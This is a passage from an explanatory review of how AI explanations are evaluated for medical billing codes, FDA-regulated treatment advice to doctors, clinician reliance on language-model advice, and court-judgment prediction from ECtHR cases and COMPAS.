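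The fee team marked many more spans per stay because it was told to mark all the evidence. The hospital team followed normal practice, in which coders stop once they have enough to justify a code. If a note mentions hypertension four times, they may mark only one mention, and a program that highlights a different one gets no credit.

Most studies score the overlap between a program's highlights and the coders' spans with a measure called F1. Precision is the share of highlighted tokens that the coders also marked, recall is the share of the coders' tokens that the program highlighted, and F1 combines them:

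$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If a program highlights four tokens and two of them are among the three that the coder marked, precision is 50%, recall is 67% and F1 is 57%. The best method that Cheng and colleagues tested had an F1 of 43%. Its F1 rose to 57% when they also gave credit for the same words elsewhere in the note, so much of the apparent error came from repeated mentions.

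Coders also disagree with each other. Each team coded three trial charts, and agreement was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.53 among the hospital coders and 0.24 among the fee coders, and rose to 0.97 and 0.96 after they discussed their differences. Some of the disagreement was harmless, as when two coders marked the same fact in different places.

### Attribution on a trained classifier

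Edin and colleagues used MDACE to test attribution methods on a classifier already trained to assign codes. Their own method, AttInGrad, multiplies each token's attention weight by a gradient score, which estimates how strongly the token affects the code's probability. For example, if a comma has an attention weight of 0.30 and a gradient score of 0.01, while "endocarditis" has 0.20 and 0.40, attention alone ranks the comma higher. The products are 0.003 and 0.08, so AttInGrad ranks "endocarditis" higher.

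| Method | What the classifier learned from | F1 (%) | Cases with nothing highlighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | codes | 36.6 | 21.1 |
| Gradient score | codes | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| AttInGrad | codes | 41.5 | 3.0 |
| AttInGrad | codes, with unimportant tokens masked | 41.9 | 2.8 |
| Attention | codes and coders' spans | 42.2 | 13.5 |

AttInGrad's results were close to those from training on spans marked by coders, which are expensive to collect. It also beat attention on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two deletion tests of faithfulness. Lower sufficiency scores are better, and with the masked training, AttInGrad's score was about half that of the classifier trained on spans.

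Training on coders' spans may improve the highlights without changing what the classifier relies on. The F1 of the classifier's gradient scores against the coders' spans barely changed, from 31.6% to 32.0%, but it should have risen more if the classifier had learned to use better evidence. Edin and colleagues suggest that the training mainly corrects faults in attention as an explanation.

### Two studies from 2025

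An F1 of about 42% can understate how useful the highlights are. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) examined 586 test cases from MDACE using Edin's classifiers and AttInGrad. In about 80% of cases, the better classifier highlighted at least one token that the coders had marked, which may be enough to direct a coder to the right part of the note. When there was no overlap, two of the researchers judged that the highlighted words meant the same as the coders' words about half the time, but they had only basic medical knowledge and did not read the context.

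These results cover only codes that the professional coders had assigned, including some the classifier missed. They exclude the wrong codes the classifier suggested, because no coder had marked evidence for those. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show whether highlights would help a reviewer catch a wrong code, or how often a wrong code comes with convincing evidence.

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, created a second collection of evidence from 150 discharge summaries in the newer MIMIC-IV database, with about 36 spans per summary, including indirect evidence such as drugs. To test faithfulness, they kept only the 200 tokens with the most attention, between 11% and 16% of the text. The precision of the most probable codes from PLM-ICD, a widely used classifier, fell by 10% when it chose among the 50 most common codes and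 by 25% when it chose among all codes. Deleting those tokens instead hurt PLM-ICD less than it hurt LAAT, another classifier. Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD's pretraining on medical text helps it use the remaining information.

To test plausibility, researchers compared highlights with the spans people had marked. They also asked large language models to find passages supporting each code, and Google's Gemini 2 Flash did best.

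| Source of the highlights | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD's attention, 200 tokens | 2.3 | 31.8 | 4.3 |
| Medical terms linked to codes | 9.6 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 21.3 | 51.5 | 30.1 |

The F1 score was only 4.3% partly because of the test's design. PLM-ICD's highlights contained almost 14 times as many tokens as people had marked, so even if the highlights had included every marked token, F1 would have been only about 13%. Gemini had a different task, since it received the correct code and had to find support for it. Its passages may justify the code, but they don't explain why PLM-ICD chose it.

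Agreement between human annotators is modest here too. When a second annotator marked evidence for some of the codes in 13 summaries, its overlap with the first annotator's evidence had an F1 of 53%. Some of the marked evidence is also doubtful. The evidence for long-term use of anticoagulants includes aspirin and Plavix, which are antiplatelet drugs and belong under other codes. A program that matches the annotators can therefore still give an auditor the wrong evidence.

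### Quoting the passage before assigning the code

A large language model can quote a passage and then write the code that follows from it, much as a human coder works. Zhang and colleagues train a model with eight billion parameters to do this, using a method they call span-centric learning:

1. A larger language model reads discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV with their codes and extracts a short passage for each code, or reports that it found none.
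2. The researchers add terms from official coding manuals, and the larger model writes further examples for rare codes. Another round of checks replaces passages that sound unnatural or don't support their code.
3. The smaller model learns to give the right code for each of about 200,000 short passages.
4. It then learns from 248 complete documents to quote the evidence and assign the codes, while continuing to practise on short passages.

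On MDACE, the codes had an F1 of 57.2%, compared with 47.0% for the same model trained on about 120,000 complete documents without evidence. *Code Like Humans* (2025), a system in which several language-model agents work together, reached 46.0% with GPT-5 in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Even with the best of these results, coders would have a lot to correct.

The quotations make this review easier. Almost 99% appear word for word in the note, so software can find them, and most of the others contain small changes, such as "fell from a ladder" for "fall from ladder". Of all the quotations, 74.5% overlap with a coder's span. Sometimes a quotation supports a code that the reference answers lack. In one note, a woman sprained her wrist by hitting a pole while playing tennis. The reference answer includes only the sprain code, but the model also assigned codes for striking an object and for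 racquet sports. It quoted "hitting her arm on a pole" and "playing tennis", so a reviewer can quickly see that the note supports both.

Even when a model quotes the note before assigning a code, the code may not depend on the quotation, because the model can still use the whole note. Similarly, a model's written reasoning may not affect its answer. Zhang and colleagues compared the quotations with the passages coders had marked, but did not test whether changing a quotation changes the code.

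### When there is no passage

In the extraction step, the larger model looked for text supporting about 1.77 million code assignments in MIMIC-IV. It found a passage for 78.2% and none for 20.6%. The researchers could not process the output for the remaining 1.2%.

A missing passage can mean that the evidence is in another document. MIMIC-IV includes discharge summaries, but the hospital's coders worked from the full chart. In MDACE, the discharge summary contained 87% of the evidence for hospital billing but only 28.5% of the evidence for doctors' fees. More than 37% of the stays also lacked their operative notes, so the coders could not confirm the procedure codes.

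The code may also be wrong. Li and colleagues' annotators found no support for about 8% of the codes in their 150 summaries. The researchers mostly attribute this to mistakes by the original coders, but some of the codes may be correct. The most common unsupported code on their list is a history of nicotine dependence, which the hospital's coders could have found elsewhere in the chart.

Finally, the search may have failed. A program can overlook an abbreviation or a diagnosis in capital letters. Beckh and colleagues found that the classifiers missed "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", which the software had split into nine fragments. The gap between the 8% that people could not support and the model's 20.6% suggests that failed searches are common, but it doesn't measure how common, because the two studies used different samples and the annotators accepted indirect evidence.

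A program that finds a passage can also be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model check the first version of their collection, only 77% of the passages supported their codes in enough detail, for example by naming the correct side of the body. The 78.2% and 20.6% therefore don't measure the shares of codes that are correct and wrong. An auditor who sees no passage should look through the rest of the chart before rejecting the code.

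### A correct passage that hardly affects the prediction

Beckh and colleagues noticed that classifiers often highlight the same diagnosis several times, such as "hypertension" in four places. In the following invented example, the probability a classifier gives for I10 depends on how many of the four mentions remain in the note.

| Mentions left in the note | Probability of I10 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 98% |
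| 3 | 97% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 0 | 2% |

The software highlights "history of hypertension" in the first paragraph, and the coder accepts the code. Deleting that phrase lowers the code's predicted probability by only one point, because the note mentions the diagnosis three more times, so the highlight looks unfaithful by the comprehensiveness test. It looks good by the sufficiency test, since the phrase alone gives a probability of 90%. Deleting all four mentions lowers the probability by 96 points.

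None of these numbers affects whether the code is right. The auditor needs to know whether a doctor documented hypertension in this patient, and one clear statement in the notes is enough. A developer who wants to know what the classifier relies on should delete all four mentions together.

A passage in a patient's notes can justify a billing code even if the classifier that assigned the code ignored the passage. Beckh and colleagues found that classifiers sometimes highlighted a drug along with the disease, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles". Suppose a classifier assigns the code for shingles only because of the drug, and a separate search program shows the coder the sentence "Admitted with shingles". The sentence is not a faithful explanation of the classifier's decision, but it still justifies the code. If another patient received acyclovir for cold sores, the classifier would wrongly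 assign the same code. An auditor would find no doctor's statement that the patient had shingles, and could reject the code without knowing how the classifier works.

An auditor checking a single code needs to know whether the notes support it more than how the model chose it. The cited passage must exist, come from a document that the coding rules allow, describe this patient's condition and be specific enough for the code. A refused loan applicant, by contrast, needs the actual reasons for the refusal.

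The auditor also needs to see the text around the highlighted passage. If the software highlights only "shingles" in "vaccinated against shingles", a wrong code looks well supported. Edin and colleagues warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations could persuade coders to accept wrong codes, so they want researchers to give faithfulness higher priority. Showing the whole sentence and its section heading would expose the shingles mistake, whether or not the highlight is faithful.

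Faithfulness matters more when the hospital wants to correct the classifier. Rejecting one wrong shingles code doesn't prevent the next one, but the developer can see what to fix if an attribution reveals that the classifier relies on acyclovir. Evidence for the assigned codes doesn't show which codes the software missed, so somebody still has to check the notes for uncoded conditions.

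## Treatment advice for doctors

In the United States, software that recommends treatments to doctors escapes regulation as a medical device only if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Congress set this condition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, interprets the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that it revised on January 6 and reissued with a minor correction on January 29. Exempt software has to meet four criteria:

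1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single blood test result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

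Software that fails one of the criteria is still legal, but it counts as a device, and its developer may need FDA clearance or approval to sell it.

The basis for a treatment recommendation includes medical knowledge as well as the facts of the case, because a doctor has to decide whether the drug suits the patient. By contrast, an auditor checking a billing code only has to find the diagnosis in the notes.

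### What the FDA wants doctors to see

Suppose a language model reads the record of a woman with a bladder infection and suggests nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic that doctors avoid when a patient's kidneys work poorly. The left column lists what the FDA recommends showing to meet the fourth criterion, and the right column gives invented examples.

| Recommended information | For the antibiotic |
|---|---|
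| Purpose, intended users and patients | For hospital doctors treating adults with bladder infections that are not emergencies |
| Inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Symptoms, allergies, current drugs, and a kidney test from the past three months |
| Method, data and validation results in plain language | A language model that searches two named guidelines, tested on 2,000 records from four hospitals and less accurate for pregnant women |
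| What is known and unknown about this patient | Last kidney test 14 months ago, no allergy list found |

The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways. The FDA also advises developers to put the most relevant information first, because a doctor given too much information can't review it either.

Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in what the doctor sees. Both programs rank drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The cancer program provides the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and lists the drugs' warnings, so it is exempt. The depression program does none of this, so it counts as a device.

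Inputs are harder to list for a language model. A risk calculator uses a few named values and can display them all, but a language model may read a hundred pages of notes, and any sentence in them may affect its suggestion. In another example, about follow-up after a mammogram, the FDA objects that the doctor can't learn which variables influenced the recommendation. A language model's explanation may leave out those variables, as the tests with planted hints showed. The developer can still quote the guideline and display the kidney test next to it, so the doctor can check the advice without knowing what produced it. The guidance doesn't settle whether that is enough, and the law firm Covington points out that it never directly addresses how AI products, such as medical chatbots for doctors, could meet the criteria.

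Software that suggests only one drug may also be subject to the FDA's device rules. The FDA used to expect a list of options in every case. It now says it won't enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, and one of its examples is a recommendation for a specific antibiotic. Covington notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Doctors can treat most bladder infections with any of several antibiotics, so a model that names only nitrofurantoin might not qualify for this exception.

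The FDA considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. Time pressure also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. If the woman's infection spread and a program warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the program would be a device however well it displayed its reasons.

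Doctors don't necessarily review a language model's answer carefully, even when they have time. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases with language models. The clinicians typed in detailed patient information, then scanned the answer for one point that confirmed their own view and moved on. They engaged more critically when the software showed its reasoning as a diagram, or when they had to address the model as a specialist and write it a formal clinical note.

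### Explanations of models that use tables

Studies of explanations for doctors measure the doctors' trust, whether they accept the advice, or whether their final decision is correct. Greater trust or acceptance is desirable only if the advice is right.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured how readily doctors accepted a program's advice on ordering blood products before operations. The 63 surgeons and physicians, all with experience of ordering them, made decisions about invented patients, saw the program's advice and decided again. The advice came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a written clinical interpretation. The doctors accepted it most readily with the interpretation. They also rated that version the easiest to use, at 73 out of 100, compared with 69 for advice with only the chart and 60 for advice alone. The study does not show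 whether the doctors ordered the right amount of blood more often, since moving towards wrong advice also counted as acceptance.

Text explanations may do better than charts partly because people like reading them. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, among medical students and members of the public. Both groups trusted Occlusion-1 more and felt they understood it better. But when the researchers accounted for whether explanations were text or charts, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart.

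Cardiologists and other cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP charts, though one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Several wanted the charts to include the normal range of each measurement. Many approved of the charts because the explanations matched their experience. One clinician was pleased to see a blood marker of heart failure at the top, as expected. Such a match makes an explanation plausible, but the prediction for that patient could still be wrong.

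### Checking an answer fact by fact

A language model's treatment advice is usually several sentences long, and one wrong sentence can make it dangerous. Atomic fact-checking splits the advice into single claims and links each one to a passage in a medical guideline. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this method on cancer treatment, in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings. The share who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%, an increase of 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of making the advice transparent.

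An overlapping team had described how such a checker works a year earlier. The system that Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*, built goes through these steps:

1. A language model answers the doctor's question with the help of passages from guidelines.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". A typical answer contains seven.
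3. It searches the guidelines again for each fact and labels the fact true or false.
4. It rewrites the false ones and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It writes a new answer from the corrected facts.

Medical experts then judged the results on three sets of questions. The last set consists of real cases from tumour boards, where specialists meet to agree on a cancer patient's treatment.

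| Questions | Wrong facts caught (%) | Flagged facts that were wrong (%) | Answers improved (%) | Answers made worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 used in development | 78 | 66 | 20 | 8 |
| 60 for testing | 47 | 100 | 12 | 0 |
| 40 from tumour boards | 44 | 97 | 40 | 6 |

The checker improved many more answers than it spoiled, but it missed more than half of the wrong facts in the tumour board cases. If an answer there contained one wrong fact among seven, the doctor would probably see all seven marked as true. The only protection would then be to open the link to the guideline. The best method for choosing which passage to display ranked the right one first for 75% of facts and in the top three for 92%. The whole process used about ten times as many tokens as the original answer, which makes it slower and more expensive.

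Adams and colleagues may have used a better checker than this one. Even so, their main result is about trust, and it does not show whether the clinicians chose better treatments or became more suspicious of wrong advice. A system that raised trust in every recommendation, right or wrong, could produce the same figures.

Doctors can't check all of the advice against guidelines. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) instructs its fact-checker to separate claims about medicine from claims about the case, and to check only the medical claims against outside sources. A doctor can use a guideline to confirm that "nitrofurantoin is a standard treatment for bladder infections", but has to look in the patient's record for evidence that "her kidneys work normally". Even if every medical claim in the advice is true, the drug could still be wrong for her, because her kidney test is 14 months old.

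Some systems therefore also trace claims to the record. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents one that matches patients to clinical trials and points out missing information that could change the decision. Clinicians who didn't know which system wrote each explanation rated its explanations above those of two alternatives on all five measures, including how well they could trace claims to the patient's chart. The clinicians were again rating explanations, not decisions.

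In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that software should give verdicts on medical claims. Many claims are too vague to be simply true or false, and people disagree about how to label them. Whether nitrofurantoin is safe for older patients, for example, depends on the dose, the length of treatment and the patient's kidney function. They would rather treat fact-checking as a conversation in which the user clarifies what they want to know.

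### Whether the cited sources support the advice

In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested whether language models cite sources that support their medical answers. Their program, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into statements and uses a language model to check each statement against the cited pages. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its statements lacked support.

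Restricting a model to good sources improves this a lot. Carl, Hetz and colleagues built UroBot, a chatbot for urologists that retrieves passages from guidelines and shows them beside its answer. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared it with ChatGPT in ten rounds of cancer cases.

| Urologists' assessment | UroBot (%) | ChatGPT (%) |
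|---|---|---|
| Recommendation correct | 73 | 50 |
| Advice attributed to a source | 74 | 30 |
| Source verifiable | 84 | 35 |

Twenty-eight percent of ChatGPT's citations were outdated or did not exist, and 83% gave no specific section. UroBot always identified the subsection and page of the guideline, but its sources were verifiable more often than its recommendations were correct. If both rates were measured on the same answers, at least 11% of those answers cited a verifiable source but gave a wrong recommendation.

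*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a system that answers questions about rare nerve diseases and links its claims to published papers. Neurologists who didn't know which system had written each answer rated this system's answers as easier to verify than those of an ordinary language model. Neither study shows what doctors do when wrong advice comes with a verifiable source.

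### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks on skin disease before a language model answers. In the test, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 text-only multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that choice, and gave a final answer. CORA gave no written reasons, so the passages were the only explanation.

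Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they disagreed with CORA, their decisions depended heavily on the citations.

| Situation | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

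Judging the passages was a sensible strategy overall, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions with a supportive passage and 66% of those without one. But when CORA was wrong and a passage seemed to support its answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such passages were often about the right disease or drug but lacked the fact needed to settle the question. A passage recommending nitrofurantoin for bladder infections would look supportive even if it left out the warning about kidneys.

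Twenty-three cases is a small sample, but the study shows that physicians can judge a source to be supportive and still be misled. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so the answer may have persuaded some of them first and made the passages seem supportive. The researchers did not vary the citations, and no group saw CORA's answer without them, so the study does not show how much of the harm the citations caused.

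### Explanations for diagnoses from images

Other experiments on language models and physicians used images, so their results may not apply to advice based on a written record. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short text and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without help. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

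Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7.2 points more often than those who got the brief answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice errors, but the results for wrong advice only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists given a list of diagnoses followed the first one 80% of the time. Those given the brief answer followed it 30.6% of the time, and those given the step-by-step reasoning followed it 30.4% of the time, so the reasoning was no better than the brief answer at helping them reject wrong advice.

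GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, against 75% for the brief answer). The advantage for radiologists remained after a statistical correction for this. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, though this excluded the cases where the advice could make the most difference. Radiologists accepted 94% of correct diagnoses when the reasoning was wrong, compared with 91% when it was correct.

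Experience affects how people use an explanation. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) showed 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians pictures of skin conditions with a model's diagnosis and one of several kinds of explanation, including similar pictures, heat maps and text by a language model. The written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and lowered it by about 21% when the model was wrong, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the model was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

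The physicians deferred to the model more when they saw its diagnosis before forming their own, especially if a written explanation came with it. Chanda's physicians always answered alone first. In an ordinary clinic, the advice may already be on the screen when doctors open the record, so they could accept more wrong advice than the physicians in that experiment did.

### Reducing automation bias

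Wrong suggestions can make doctors much less accurate even when the suggestions come without an explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

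Explanations do not reliably keep doctors from trusting wrong recommendations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that explanations sometimes increase that trust. It also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. This is a reason to prefer explanations that make the output quicker to check, such as the date and value of a kidney test, over ones that add more text to read. Training doctors to use AI does not fully solve the problem either. Chanda and colleagues mention a study in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered the accuracy of physicians who had received such training.

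There is better evidence, from the skin study, for asking doctors for a decision before showing them the advice. Chanda and colleagues suggest three further changes that nobody has yet tested on CORA. The software could warn the doctor when its search found little, show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and ask for an explicit check before the doctor changes an answer.

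Automation bias may also be weaker in real clinics than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some specialists received material from a chatbot before the consultation. A classifier could hardly distinguish their clinical notes from those of specialists who received nothing, so the first group probably didn't copy the chatbot's text. However, this doesn't show how they would have reacted to a serious error.

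### Is validation enough?

Some researchers think medicine should focus on validating models, by testing them on many patients, rather than on explaining them. Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors were right to prescribe both because experience and trials showed that the drugs worked. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam added that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced a model's output without showing how the model used it. They recommend thorough validation,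 including at hospitals that had no part in the model's development.

Chanda's results give this view some support. The published counts are enough to calculate how many of the 736 answers would have been right under different policies.

| Policy | Right answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 521 | 70.8 |
| Physician after seeing CORA's answer and sources | 608 | 82.6 |
| Always accept CORA's answer | 644 | 87.5 |
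| Choose the right answer whenever either had it | 692 | 94.0 |

The physicians would have done better, on average, by accepting every answer without reading the sources. Rahdari and colleagues summarise a trial with a broadly similar result, in which 92 physicians planned the care of patients described in writing. Those using GPT-4 scored higher than those using ordinary resources, but not detectably higher than GPT-4 alone.

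Validation, however, measures average accuracy, and a doctor has to judge the model's advice for one patient. Suppose a model suggests a suitable antibiotic for 90% of 1,000 test patients, but for only 60% of the 50 whose kidneys work poorly. Its accuracy for the other 950 is almost 92%, so the poor results for those 50 barely lower the overall figure. A doctor treating someone with poor kidney function should trust the model much less than the 90% suggests.

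Reporting results by subgroup, as the FDA recommends, helps with kidney disease. But the woman with the bladder infection may also be pregnant, allergic to two antibiotics and taking a drug for epilepsy, and few test patients, if any, will share that combination. A doctor's judgment could also add to a validated model. In the last row of the table, CORA was wrong in 48 cases in which the physician had been right at first, and a physician who accepted every answer would have got all 48 wrong. The physician and the model had the same information in these exam-style questions, whereas a real patient may mention an allergy that nobody has written down.

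London's comparison with drugs also works less well for a model that writes advice. A drug trial tests a fixed substance for a stated condition, and the label lists the patients who should not take it. A language model answers a different question each time. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) explains that developers could check a risk calculator against what happened to each patient, but there is no single correct paragraph to compare with a written answer. Clinicians have to read the answers, and there are too many for them to keep up. Language models that check the answers in their place are good at detecting added or altered statements, but little better than chance at detecting omissions, such as a missing instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns.

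Doctors also find it hard to use validation results. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024) gave physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, along with a model's predictions and information on the model's quality. After reading that information, the physicians considered the model more reliable, but most could not describe how it had been validated. The validation summary that the FDA recommends could also raise doctors' confidence without helping them judge whether the results apply to their patients. Hospitals may be better able to assess validation before they buy the software.

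Doctors need validation to know how far to trust a model in general, and an explanation to notice when a particular patient is an exception. The explanations also need testing, because CORA's sources helped physicians correct their mistakes but also accompanied most of the cases in which they gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion. Chanda and colleagues want developers to report separately how often doctors resist the system when it is wrong. They also propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong recommendations with sources that support them, contradict them or only match the topic. For the bladder infection, the experiment would include records with an outdated kidney test and count how many doctors order a new one before prescribing.

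## Predicting court judgments from case documents

When a court decides a case, it has to give reasons that the losing side can examine. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg considered a Turkish prison's refusal to hand over printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court started from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are lawful and necessary for aims such as preventing disorder. It then found that Turkish law allowed the refusal and that staff could not reasonably check large amounts of loose paper for messages from outside. Published books don't carry the same risk, so the Court treated them differently. A judgment also normally relates the case to the court's past decisions and answers the losing side's arguments.

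Suppose a model predicted this ruling, and a feature attribution method scored "prison", "photocopies" and "security" highest. The prisoner would not learn which rule applied or why the complaint failed. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) point out in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* that no accepted legal theory explains how individual words or sentences affect the outcome of a case. They add that clients can sue lawyers for negligent advice, so lawyers need to be able to check what a prediction is based on.

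### COMPAS and the Loomis case

American courts already use predictions based on tabular data. COMPAS, the risk score that researchers use as a test dataset, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, based on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (2016), an article from Today's General Counsel, the topics of COMPAS's 137 questions include criminal history, age, employment, education, social life, drug use and beliefs. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, keeps the formula secret.

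Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that nobody could test the accuracy of a secret formula. An expert witness said the court didn't know whether COMPAS compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

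In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider the score within certain limits, and that the score had not determined the sentence in this case because the judge had given independent reasons. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's page on *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

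Even when the formula is secret, a defendant can compare the listed inputs with the criminal file and point out a wrong entry. A language model that reads a case file has no such list. The ruling also said that the score could support the judge's reasons for a sentence but not replace them. In Wisconsin, a judge who imposes a sentence without explaining the reasoning makes an error that a higher court can correct.

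### Cases from Strasbourg

Much of the research on predicting judgments from text uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights, because the Court publishes its judgments online and divides them into standard sections. Applicants allege that a state has violated one or more articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court first checks whether an application is admissible, for example whether the applicant has already tried the national courts. In 2015, it rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and delivered 891 judgments on the merits. In the usual prediction task, a model takes the facts section of a judgment as input and predicts whether the Court found a violation.

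*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic study. It used 584 cases about three articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the court had found a violation in half of them. The model was a weighted sum of the most frequent words and short phrases, and it predicted 79% of the outcomes correctly on average. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (2019) introduced a larger dataset of about 11,000 cases and neural networks that did better than word counts. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) proposed using whole paragraphs as explanations instead of single words. It also included 50 cases in which an expert had marked the relevant paragraphs.

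The Court writes the facts section itself, which is a problem for all these studies. Its staff draft the section during the proceedings and don't finalise it until the Court has reached its decision. If the Court has decided that a prison neglected a sick prisoner, the drafter may describe every missed appointment in detail, but may cover them all in one sentence if the Court found no violation. A model could learn to predict the ruling from the amount of detail. This would not help a lawyer with a new application, because the Court has not yet written the facts section.

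Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the Court might word the facts to fit an outcome. They thought this risk was limited, partly because the Court usually takes the facts from national courts and the parties rarely dispute them. Medvedeva and colleagues later found that rulings are harder to predict from documents written before the decision.

### Removing irrelevant signals

Models also picked up much cruder signals. T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found that the word "represented" appeared in 68% of the training cases labelled as non-violations in the 2019 dataset, but in 17% of those with a violation. Almost three quarters of these non-violations were inadmissible applications, whose merits the Court never considered. Their facts sections usually start with a standard sentence that includes the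 applicant's legal representation. In other judgments, it is in a section that the dataset leaves out. When the researchers added "represented" to the facts of a case with a violation, trained models changed their prediction.

Paragraph numbers were another signal. The first number in the text averaged 1.8 for non-violations and 6.1 for violations, because admissible cases have another numbered section before the facts. When the researchers removed the numbers from the test cases, the original model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 81% to 51%.

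They removed such signals in four steps:

1. Delete the paragraph numbers.
2. Train very small decision trees to predict the outcome from single words, record the words they use, remove those words and repeat.
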